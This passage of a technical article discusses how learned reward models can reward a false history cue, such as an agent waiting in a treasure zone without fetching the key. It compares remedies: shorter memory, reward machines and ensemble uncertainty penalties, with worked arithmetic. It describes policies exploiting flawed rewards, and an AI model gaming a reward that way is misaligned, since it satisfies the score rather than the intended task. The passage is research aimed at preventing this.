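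To correct for a history cue, g would need history as an input. If the state doesn't show whether the agent has the key, a correction that lowers the reward for waiting in the treasure zone without the key also lowers it for waiting there with the key.

### Less memory, or clearer memory

A reward model with less memory has fewer false cues to use, but it may also lose information about a real cause. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must visit two zones without touching lava. Two runs can end with the same position and the same compressed memory even though only one of them touched the lava. If a reward model's input covers only the last 20 steps and the agent touches lava at step 5, the input no longer includes that event by step 25. The lava then becomes a hidden cause, like the food in the Feeding experiment. Training an adversary to remove past events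 from the network's features, as in imitation learning, carries the same risk.

A small memory can also hold the wrong information. In the Key task, Early and colleagues' two-number memory still recorded the agent's starting place and drifted during the long wait. The study didn't compare memory sizes, so it doesn't show whether limiting the size reduced such errors.

An explicit memory, such as a reward machine, avoids the drift. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines a reward machine as a finite set of memory states, rules for how named events change the state, and a reward for each combination of state and events. The Key task needs only two states, "no key" and "key". Entering the key zone changes the state to "key", and being in the treasure zone in that state gives a reward of one point. Waiting in the treasure zone, for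 any length of time, doesn't change the state.

Using a reward machine requires someone to name the relevant events and detect them reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns the machine from noisy numerical rewards rather than comparisons, and notes that the smallest machine that fits can make the reward easier to interpret. Choosing the smallest machine doesn't help, however, when two explanations are the same size. If every agent that fetched the key also passed a certain doorway, "has the key" and "has passed the doorway" would fit equally well, and each needs two states.

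The best evidence for explicit flags still comes from Tien and colleagues, whose "scratched" flag recorded a real cause of the reward. Nobody has shown what happens when designers supply both correct and irrelevant flags.

### Penalising uncertainty

Developers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and lower the score where they disagree:

cautious score = average score − k × standard deviation

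Suppose five models score a step in the treasure zone after a long wait without the key. Two correctly give 0 and three give 1. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so with k = 1 the cautious score is only 0.11. If all five give 1 when the agent has the key, the cautious score for that step is 1, which gives the policy a strong incentive to fetch the key.

The protection disappears if all five models make the same mistake, which can easily happen when they share data and design. In the box example, five training runs that start near zero would all reach about the same even split between size and redness, so the models would agree. The penalty can also discourage good behaviour that is new, such as a faster route to the key. Training five models also takes about five times as much compute as training one.

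Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included methods that use disagreement to choose questions, not to penalise a policy. There appears to be no published test of an uncertainty penalty on a false history cue. A simple first step would be to run the no-key probe through all five models. If they disagree, the penalty can have an effect. If they all give the waiting agent a high score, the error is in the data or design they share, and a larger k won't help.
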